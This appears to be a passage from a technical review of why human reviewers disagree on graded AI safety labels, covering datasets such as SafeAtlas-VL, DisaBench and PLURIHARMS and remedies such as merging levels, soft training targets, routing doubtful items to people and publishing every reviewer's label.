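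They then split the advantage of ranking over labelling into parts. For the median of 14 open models on MSSBench's chat questions, a better cut-off would have recovered 4.1 percentage points. Overlap between the scores of safe and unsafe scenes accounted for 5.5 points. Another 3.4 points came from rankings that held only within a matched pair, such as the two train scenes, and disappeared when the models compared scenes from unrelated situations. Moving the cut-off can therefore fix only some of the errors, even if a model applies it with perfect consistency.

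The same theory can predict how well people would label SafeAtlas-VL directly. A distance of 0.65 in a comparison corresponds to a d′ of 0.92. If the five levels are evenly spaced and equally common, with cut-offs midway between them, a reviewer would choose the labelled level 48% of the time and be within one level of it 90% of the time. The rate of exact agreement would be 68% for the two outer levels but only 35% for the three middle ones, which can be confused with a neighbour on either side.

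In the direct labelling study, 52.5% of labels matched exactly and 83.8% were within one level. The model comes close on exact matches, considering that it describes a single reviewer and the study used the most common answer of five. It underestimates large disagreements, predicting that 10% of labels will be off by two or more levels, when the actual share was 16%. Small random errors explain most of the confusion between neighbouring levels, but something else seems to be causing many of the larger disagreements.

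The balance may differ in other safety datasets, though small disagreements are common there too. The students who labelled AIMS, for example, disagreed mostly over adjacent categories.

### Reviewers who agree on the order but not the cut-offs

Two people can perceive the same risk in every item and still give different labels. *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) represents this with a personal set of thresholds for each reviewer. For example, a reviewer assigns a score of 3 when the perceived severity passes their threshold for a 3.

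*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tests language models for harms to disabled people, such as dangerous advice or pity. Four reviewers, who between them had experience of impaired mobility, low vision, neurodiversity and mental illness, rated how harmful each of 175 prompts was, from 1 to 5. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the 12 categories of harm almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

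If the team had counted every rating of 3 or more as harmful, the most lenient reviewer would have classified at most half of the prompts as harmful, while the strictest would have classified at least half that way. Showing reviewers agreed examples of prompts rated 2, 3 and 4 would probably remove much of this difference.

The 0.99 measures agreement on category averages, not on individual prompts. Each category has at least 10 prompts, and averaging over them removes much of the noise. For individual ratings of harmfulness, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.63. Kim and colleagues also report that each reviewer gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability, which is hard to reconcile with nearly identical rankings unless the effect was small. The reviewers included the authors, who designed the categories together and so probably had similar ideas about which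 were worst.

A team can recalibrate the scores when only the cut-offs differ, but recalibration achieves very little if the order itself is wrong. *T-IMPACT* (Singh, Yadav and Singh, 2026) provides an example with 98,786 news-style pairs of pictures and captions, most of them altered by models. Severity here means how much the alteration changes the story a reader would take away. Adding glasses to a construction worker is minor, while removing the worker from the picture is severe.

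Three people rated 500 altered pairs. Exact agreement was 17.2%, and adjacent agreement was 46.5%. The 17.2% presumably counts only the pairs on which all three agreed, because two people choosing at random would match a third of the time if they used the dataset's three levels. Three people choosing at random would all agree on 11% of pairs, so the result is better than chance but still poor.

Singh and colleagues compared human ratings with an automatic severity score, before and after recalibrating the score to match the ratings. The last row compares each person's ratings with the average of the other two people's.

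| Score compared with people's ratings | Rank correlation | Quadratic weighted kappa | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic score, original | 0.025 | −0.012 | 0.330 |
| Automatic score, recalibrated | 0.115 | 0.035 | 0.258 |
| One person against the other two | 0.428 | 0.383 | 0.291 |

The recalibrated score had a smaller average error than people did, but it hardly reflected which alterations were more severe. Singh and colleagues explain that recalibration pushed the scores towards the middle, where most of the ratings were. Their method could correct badly placed cut-offs by stretching the scale or merging neighbouring scores, but it could not correct the order because it could never move a lower-scored item above a higher-scored one.

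Disagreement between reviewers limits how well any automatic score can do, because no score can consistently match people who contradict each other. But a rank correlation of 0.115 is so far below 0.428 that this disagreement can't be the main reason the automatic score does poorly.

### Items that leave out the context

Reviewers may also disagree because an item does not contain enough information to judge it. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) examines 5,372 comments that reviewers wrote while rating 1,000 generated pictures and their prompts. One picture, made from the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", shows a man who seems to be covered in blood. Twenty-eight reviewers marked it as violent, and four marked it as not harmful. Several noted that people who had not read the prompt would mistake the paint for blood.

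Those reviewers could see the prompt and still had to decide whether to judge the picture with or without it. In SafeAtlas-VL, a picture item contains only the picture, so one reviewer may assume that the red liquid is paint and another that it is blood. They will choose levels far apart, even if they agree about how bad each situation would be. Missing context can produce the large, confident disagreements that Thurstone's model does not predict.

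The same study asked people how harmful they found each picture and how harmful they thought others would find it. They consistently rated the harm to others as greater. If a question mentions only "risk", each reviewer has to decide whose risk to rate, so two reviewers with the same views could easily give different answers.

Shang and colleagues handled missing context in the AURA-Eval audit by removing items. They dropped four samples because the situation was ambiguous and contained no clear user request, and four more because several labels were defensible. Removing items that cannot be judged makes sense for a benchmark, but it raises the measured agreement. A filter in use will still receive such items, so the benchmark's makers should report how many they removed.

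### Differences in experience and values

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) designed a dataset to study disagreement. They had a model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected 150 prompts, mostly from the middle of the range. One hundred people then rated every prompt from 0 to 100. The instructions gave a question about the weather as an example of 0 and one about trafficking children as an example of 100, and people had to judge everything in between according to their own values.

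Ratings varied most for prompts the model had written to score between 0.4 and 0.8 on its own scale from 0 to 1. One such prompt asks which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. Some people may read it as a research question and others as a request for a method. Part of the pattern is unavoidable because ratings near the end of a scale can vary in only one direction. The lack of an agreed example for the middle of the scale probably also widened the spread.

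Li, Mire and colleagues then looked for characteristics that predicted the ratings. Features of the prompts, such as the kind of harm, explained 27% of the variance. Reviewers' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more toxic behaviour online tended to give higher ratings, while men and people with more education or more liberal politics tended to give lower ones. Although these patterns are real, a person's age and politics are very poor predictors of how they will rate a particular prompt.

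GPT-4.1 predicted a person's ratings more accurately from that person's earlier ratings than from average ratings. When it was given an individual's ratings for 100 prompts, its average error in predicting their ratings for the other 50 was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 points when it was given average ratings instead. Some of the disagreement is therefore stable, since random errors could not have helped to predict later answers.

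The stable part may not reflect values, because a person who rates everything 20 points higher than others is also easy to predict, even if they rank the prompts in exactly the same order. Subtracting each person's average rating before repeating the test would show how much of the improvement came from different views about particular harms. Even with 100 earlier ratings, the error was still large, at nearly 20 points, so much of the variation remained unexplained.

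Mishra and colleagues examined more directly whether groups of people order the levels differently. People of different ages, genders and ethnicities rated pictures and their prompts from 0 to 4, and five trained experts labelled each one safe or unsafe. The researchers measured how well each group's scores separated what the experts considered unsafe from what they considered safe, and whether the experts' share of unsafe verdicts rose with each step up the scale.

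All the groups were about equally good at separating clearly different items, but groups of East Asian and Latin American reviewers were the worst at telling neighbouring levels apart. Among East Asian reviewers, the share of unsafe verdicts did not rise consistently as the score rose from 1 to 3. Across all reviewers, neighbouring levels were also harder to tell apart for biased content than for sexual or violent content.

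The experts' verdicts served as the reference, so a group that cares about something the experts' guidelines ignore will have scores that look disordered even if they are perfectly consistent. The disorder therefore does not show that these groups were careless. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified model cannot fully separate how people perceive severity from how they use the scale. A better test of consistency would be whether people from the same group agree with each other on the small steps.

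In the second task of *DisaBench*, two reviewers labelled each of 525 model responses harmful or safe, and they disagreed on 27.2%. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, but for pity, kappa was only 0.09. Kim and colleagues argue that vague guidelines cannot be the reason, because reviewers using the same guidelines agreed on clear-cut cases. This is not quite convincing, since guidelines can be precise about physical danger and vague about pity. Still, disabled people disagree about whether admiration for "overcoming" a disability is kind or demeaning, and more precise guidelines would not change their views.

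### Noise to average away, or information to keep

Dataset makers usually treat disagreement as noise. They collect several labels for each item and keep the average or the most common one. This works well if reviewers' errors are independent. One reviewer who has to choose between two items 0.65 apart is right 74% of the time. If all the noise came from independent errors, averaging the impressions of five reviewers would raise this to 93%.

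Adding reviewers helps much less if part of the noise comes from real differences between items at the same level. If those differences made up half of the variance, five reviewers would agree with the labelled order 80% of the time, and no number of reviewers would get above 82%. The remaining reversals would be correct judgements, because the levels overlap.

The opposing view is that averaging labels loses the information in raters' disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites research in which disagreement reflected ambiguity in the items rather than carelessness, and argues that treating the combined label as the truth is especially dangerous where safety is at stake. An average of 3 on a five-level scale can mean that everyone chose 3, or that half chose 1 and half chose 5. A filter trained on the average cannot tell these cases apart, although a developer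 might want to handle them very differently.

Oesterling and colleagues found that majority votes in the DICES conversations hid objections in most demographic groups. College-educated reviewers, for instance, tended to object when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. The researchers propose adding the rules of under-represented groups to the rules that describe the majority. This would make their objections count, but the rules can only mark a conversation as unsafe. The resulting filter would block whatever any of the groups objects to, and people who consider the material harmless would have no equivalent way to influence the result.

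Each view is right about a different kind of disagreement. Averaging is sensible when reviewers differ by one level and would often change their own answers on another day, because little is lost. When the same people keep objecting to the same kind of item, averaging hides a choice about whose standard to follow. The evidence from SafeAtlas-VL suggests that confusion between neighbouring levels is mostly of the first kind. Reversals between items with very different scores are more likely to reflect a difference in standards, though bad scores could also explain them.

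### Which remedies work on which source

Training, extra reviewers and clearer definitions are the usual responses to low agreement. Each addresses some sources of disagreement but does little about others.

| Source of disagreement | Training | More reviewers per item | Clearer definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation in judgement | Helps somewhat | Works well | Helps somewhat |
| Different cut-offs | Works well with examples near each boundary | Evens out strict and lenient reviewers | Helps if they say where each level ends |
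| Missing context | Little effect | Exposes the problem but does not solve it | Helps if they say what to assume |
| Vague criterion | Spreads the trainer's interpretation | Exposes the gap | Works well |
| Different values | May hide the disagreement | Measures it | Settles the label but not the disagreement |
| Overlap between the levels themselves | No effect | Limited effect | Helps only if the makers redraw the levels |

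Training nearly always raises agreement in the short term, so it is easy to overrate. Reviewers can learn to reproduce the trainer's answers without sharing the trainer's judgement. This is fine when they are learning a rule such as "judge only the response", which some DICES reviewers had misunderstood. It is less useful when experts disagree because they use different professional frameworks, as the psychiatrists did.

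Ten reviewers with similar backgrounds will give a precise estimate of what people like them think, but adding more such reviewers won't show whether other people would agree with the label. To find that out, a team has to recruit people who might see the item differently and report their answers separately.

Clearer definitions work best when neighbouring labels describe different things. In *Guarding with Judgment*, one intermediate action adds a warning and the other asks for more information, and when two reviewers both chose an intermediate action, they usually chose the same one. By contrast, *safe leaning disputed* and *boundary uncertain* describe different amounts of disagreement between judge models, so a reviewer who sees only the item cannot apply those definitions.

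A team that does not know why its reviewers disagree can have five of them label 100 items, then label the same items again a few weeks later without seeing their first answers. If reviewers often change their own labels, this suggests random variation. If a reviewer is consistent but always chooses a level higher than the others, the cut-offs differ. If reviewers are consistent but rank the items differently, the team should ask them to explain their answers on those items. Their reasons will often show whether they imagined different situations, read the criterion differently, or understood each other and still disagreed.

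## Using labels whose neighbouring levels overlap

Labels in the right order are still useful when people often confuse adjacent levels, as long as nobody treats each level as exact. A dataset's makers can merge levels, train on targets that spread probability over several levels, or use a continuous score. They can also have people settle doubtful items, or publish the separate judgements behind each label. Merging levels loses information, and having people settle doubtful items costs money.

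### Merging levels

Merging two levels removes all disagreements between them but leaves those across the remaining boundaries. The table uses the model that predicted 48% exact agreement for SafeAtlas-VL, with five evenly spaced and equally common levels. Level 1 is *safe core* and level 5 is *unsafe core*.

| Groups after merging | Reviewer chooses the labelled group | The same, for items in the middle group |
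|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 48% | 35% |
| 1–2, 3, 4–5 | 71% | 35% |
| 1, 2–4, 5 | 70% | 72% |
| 1–2, 3–5 | 83.5% | – |

Part of the improvement comes from chance agreement, which rises from 20% with five levels to 52% with the two groups in the last row. The two ways of making three groups give almost the same overall agreement, but only the one with a wide middle group makes the middle easier to recognize.

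Merging the levels into two groups, safe and unsafe, reduces mismatches from about 52 to about 16.5 per 100 items. Of the remaining mismatches, 78% are between levels 2 and 3, which sit on either side of the line between the two groups. Confusing these levels is now a more serious mistake, because it labels a safe item unsafe or the reverse, whereas before the label was only one level off.

Ferrao and colleagues justify merging AIMS's four labels into two by pointing out that most of the students' disagreements were between adjacent labels. But "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are also adjacent, and merging leaves them in separate categories. After merging, kappa was only 0.55. If the students used the two merged labels about equally often, they disagreed on more than a fifth of the comparisons.

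SafeAtlas-VL's benchmark has 400 requests at each level and counts *boundary uncertain* as unsafe, so this level supplies a third of the 1,200 unsafe requests. If the unsafe shares from the older datasets held here, about 252 of the 1,200 unsafe requests would be safe by the older labels, and 95 of the 800 safe requests would be unsafe. If *boundary uncertain* counted as safe instead, about 75 of the 800 unsafe requests would be safe by the older labels, and 318 of the 1,200 safe requests would be unsafe. The total number of mismatches would rise only from 347 to 394, but most would now be harmful requests counted as safe. Whether that is worse than counting harmless requests as unsafe depends on what the filter is for.

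It is therefore best to keep the levels and let users merge them. Qwen3Guard (Qwen, 2025), a safety filter, lets users count its "controversial" verdict as either safe or unsafe. On the ToxicChat benchmark, the largest version has an F1 score of 82.8 if controversial items count as safe and 68.9 if they count as unsafe. On Aegis, counting them as unsafe works better, with a score of 91.4 compared with 76.0. A smaller version trained without the "controversial" label scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis. With the label, it scored 80.9 and 90.9 under the better choice for each benchmark. Qwen made that choice from the test results, so a new user would need some labelled examples to make it fairly.

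Ding, Li and colleagues (*FlexGuard*, 2026) tested filters on data labelled with five severity levels, placing the cut between safe and unsafe at three different points. Qwen3Guard's F1 score on requests fell from 83.0 with the strictest cut to 67.1 with the loosest, even though they adjusted its threshold each time. Part of this drop occurs because the unsafe share of the test set falls from 50% to 25%, which would lower the score of a filter that flagged everything from 66.7 to 40.0. Their own filter, which they trained on severity scores, fell only from 84.0 to 78.3.

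Wang and colleagues also found a large advantage for graded labels. Models trained on binary labels had an average F1 of about 68 over 11 tests, compared with 78 to 79 for models trained on five levels. However, the binary training data left out the three middle levels instead of merging them, so the binary models learned from fewer and easier examples. A fairer comparison would keep every item and change only the number of labels.

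### Training on soft targets

Ordinary training treats a label as certain. Label smoothing moves some of the probability to other labels, usually in equal amounts. Wang and colleagues move more of it to nearby levels. For an item with label y, the weight of level ℓ is:

weight = exp(−(ℓ − y)² / (2γ²))

With a width γ of 0.75, an item at level 3 has a weight of 1 for level 3, 0.411 for levels 2 and 4, and 0.029 for levels 1 and 5. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.879, gives 53% for level 3, 22% each for levels 2 and 4, and 1.5% each for levels 1 and 5. For an item at level 1, the same calculation gives 69% for level 1, 29% for level 2 and 2% for level 3.

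The model learns from these shares by estimating the probability that an item lies above each of the first four levels. With a hard label of 3, the targets are 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%. With smoothing, they are 98.5%, 76.6%, 23.4% and 1.5%, so training penalises the model less for being unsure about a neighbouring level.

Smoothing needs no new labels, but it gives every item at a given level the same uncertainty, however clear the item is. The smoothed targets also understate how far people differ from the machine labels. They put 97% to 98% of the probability within one level of the machine label, but only 83.8% of the reviewers' modal labels were that close. Training with soft targets gave only a slightly higher average F1 (80.4 to 81.2) than training with hard ones (79.8 to 80.9).

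If several people have labelled each item, their votes can serve as the target instead. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human labels each. The loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the labels people chose, was 0.51 for training on the votes, 0.63 for uniform smoothing and 0.73 for training on the majority label. Accuracy differed by only about one percentage point. With only five votes per photograph, the loss was 0.59 when the model received their average and about 0.56 when it received one vote at a time.

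*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) found that training on votes brought predictions an average of 32% closer to people's labels across three datasets, without reducing accuracy. One of the datasets had fewer than seven labels per item. The paper recommends collecting several labels for subjective tasks such as safety, but acknowledges the expense. Neither paper tested safety data, but votes have an advantage there too, because they show which items are doubtful.

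### Why a model can beat the labels it learned from

Wang and colleagues' largest trained model matched the reviewers' modal labels better than the original machine labels did. On the same 600 items, exact agreement was 59.8% for the model and 52.5% for the original labels. Agreement within one level was 91.7% for the model and 83.8% for the original labels, so the model was off by two or more levels on about 50 items, compared with 97 for the original labels. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.806 for the model and 0.734 for the original labels.

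This can happen because training averages over similar items. Suppose 100 nearly identical requests belong at level 3, but the judges' errors put 20 at level 2 and 20 at level 4. A model that cannot tell the requests apart will learn to predict level 3 for all of them, so all its predictions will be correct even though only 60 of the 100 training labels were.

*A Framework using Contrastive Learning for Classification with Noisy Labels* (2021) corrupted the labels of a standard image dataset and trained a model on them. The model's predictions were more accurate than the corrupted labels, and the gain grew with the amount of corruption. According to *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher* (2023), a model trained on another model's labels learns the accurate ones faster than the noisy ones, and can then use what it has learned to improve on the noisy labels.

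Averaging does not remove a mistake that most of the labels share. If Qwen3Guard's inability to see the pictures had lowered 60 of the 100 labels to level 2, the model would learn level 2 for all 100 requests and be less accurate than its labels. On SafeAtlas-VL's benchmark, the trained model matched the machine labels exactly 71.5% of the time. The items are different from the 600 that people labelled, but the higher figure suggests that the model learned the judges' standard better than it learned people's.

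The improvement is therefore good evidence that some label errors were random, but it does not show that the remaining labels are right or that the model judges risk as well as a person. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the five reviewers agreed, so it is unclear how much better than 59.8% any model could do. Dataset makers who want to publish the model's predictions should add them beside the original labels, because an audit of the old labels does not reliably measure the accuracy of the new ones.

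### How large a difference in score matters

The trained model's risk score is the average of the five levels, weighted by their predicted probabilities and rescaled to run from 0 to 100, so adjacent levels are 25 points apart. Wang and colleagues tested these scores on 600 pairs, with equal numbers of picture, request and response pairs, and took the five reviewers' most common answer as the human verdict.

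| Difference in score | Higher-scored item riskier | Tie | Lower-scored item riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 points | 34.4% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| 5 to under 15 | 52.5% | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| 15 to under 30 | 86.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 30 to under 50 | 90.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

Scores less than 5 points apart are best treated as equal. When reviewers did see a difference between such items, they agreed with the score order only 55% of the time, which is close to chance. A difference of 5 to 15 points is weak evidence of the order. At 15 points or more, the order is dependable enough for most purposes, such as deciding which items to review first, although reviewers still reverse about one pair in 13. If a reversal would have serious consequences, 50 points is a safer minimum.

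These limits are approximate, because Wang and colleagues do not report how many pairs were in each group. With 120 pairs, the 95% interval for the 86.8% would run from about 80% to 92%. The study also compared pictures only with pictures, requests with requests and responses with responses, so its results are not evidence that a picture scored 60 is riskier than a response scored 40.

A filter still needs a cut-off to act on a score. Wang and colleagues use 40 for their own benchmark, and they used validation data to choose cut-offs from 20 to 65 for the 11 outside tests. The smoothed training targets for the five levels correspond to scores of about 8, 26, 50, 74 and 92. At a cut-off of 20, which they used in seven of the tests, nearly everything above *safe core* therefore counts as unsafe, while at 65 typical *boundary uncertain* items count as safe. Wherever the cut-off is, items just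 above and just below it get opposite verdicts because of a difference that people can barely perceive.

### Sending doubtful items to people

One way to find doubtful items is to have a model label each item several times. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) did this for a safety dataset in eight languages used in Southeast Asia. The model labelled each item ten times, choosing from five levels scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Items averaging below 0.33 became "safe", those above 0.66 "harmful", and the rest "sensitive".

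This avoids publishing five levels that people might confuse, but a single answer can still decide the label. Seven answers of 0.25 and three of 0.5 average 0.325, which is safe, while six and four average 0.35, which is sensitive. The average also doesn't distinguish split answers from unanimous ones, since five answers of "safe" and five of "harmful" give the same 0.5 as ten of "sensitive". Publishing the ten answers would preserve this difference.

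The repeated answers made labelling more than a hundred times slower than with a filter that answers once. They also all came from one model, so they could not reveal its consistent mistakes. Thirty-two native speakers each reviewed 100 samples and found the safety label correct in about 92%. The team had already removed every item whose label did not match the level requested from the generating model, which probably removed many borderline cases.

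*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a TikTok system in which a model estimates the probability that a video breaks a rule. For simpler rules, the system accepts the model's label if the probability is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. A human reviewer labels the videos in between, and if the reviewer disagrees with the model, a second reviewer casts the deciding vote. For more subjective rules, the model replaces one of the two reviewers who would normally label each video.

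This reduced human work by 27% for sexually suggestive videos, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotion, and the labels were no worse than those from human labelling. That standard was not very high, since human labels for sexually suggestive videos had an F1 score of only 0.73. Chen and colleagues considered using a second model as the extra voter, but it added little because it often gave the same label as the first.

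TikTok also checks a sample of the automatically accepted labels, at the same rate as it checks human labels, which can reveal mistakes the model made with high confidence.

If a tenth of SafeAtlas-VL's 1.27 million requests and responses were close to the cut-off, one human review of each would take about 2,000 hours in total, at the AIMS median of 57 seconds per item. Ding and colleagues raised the pace of review from about 25 items an hour to 90 by having reviewers correct a model's labels, but this makes reviewers more likely to anchor on those labels.

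A senior reviewer settled the remaining disagreements in that project. This works well for correcting misreadings of a rule, but when reviewers disagree because they hold different values, it only replaces their disagreement with one person's view. In SafeAtlas-VL, a human decision about a request or response should also go in a separate field. If the decision replaced the level, *unsafe core* would sometimes mean that three judges agreed and sometimes that a person had overruled them.

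### Publishing every reviewer's label

If a dataset publishes only one label per item, users can't tell how easily that label could have been different. Oesterling and colleagues had several models label items from BeaverTails as safe or unsafe, and any two of the models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. Users who have the individual labels can take the majority label, train on all the votes, or count an item as unsafe if even one reviewer labelled it unsafe. If each reviewer has an anonymous number, users can also distinguish strict reviewers from those who see a different kind of risk.

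Collecting the labels is the main cost, and a few votes show opinion only roughly. If the population is evenly divided about an item, five randomly chosen reviewers will still split 4–1 or 5–0 more than a third of the time. It makes sense to spend the money where a wrong label does the most damage, usually the test set. Reviewing each of the 5,000 items in SafeAtlas-VL's benchmark five times would take about 400 hours at the AIMS pace, a fifth of the time for the single review of training items described above.

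### Figures to include in the documentation

Which of these options is best depends on the user's policy and budget, so the documentation should give enough detail for users to decide.

| Figure | What users can decide with it |
|---|---|
| Machine levels against reviewers' levels, for each kind of item | Which levels to merge and how widely to smooth |
| Agreement between reviewers on the same items | How closely a model could be expected to match people |
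| Right, tied and reversed pairs at each boundary | Whether two levels are worth keeping apart |
| Results with the safe/unsafe cut one level higher and lower | Whether the published cut suits their policy |
| Right, tied and reversed pairs by difference in score, with the number of pairs | The smallest difference in score to rely on |
| Number of items at each level and near the cut-off | How much human review would cost |
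| Error rate among labels accepted without review | Whether routing misses too many mistakes |

Wang and colleagues could supply the first two rows without new labelling, because five reviewers have already assigned levels to the 600 items. The first row would need three five-by-five tables, one each for pictures, requests and responses, for a total of 75 numbers.
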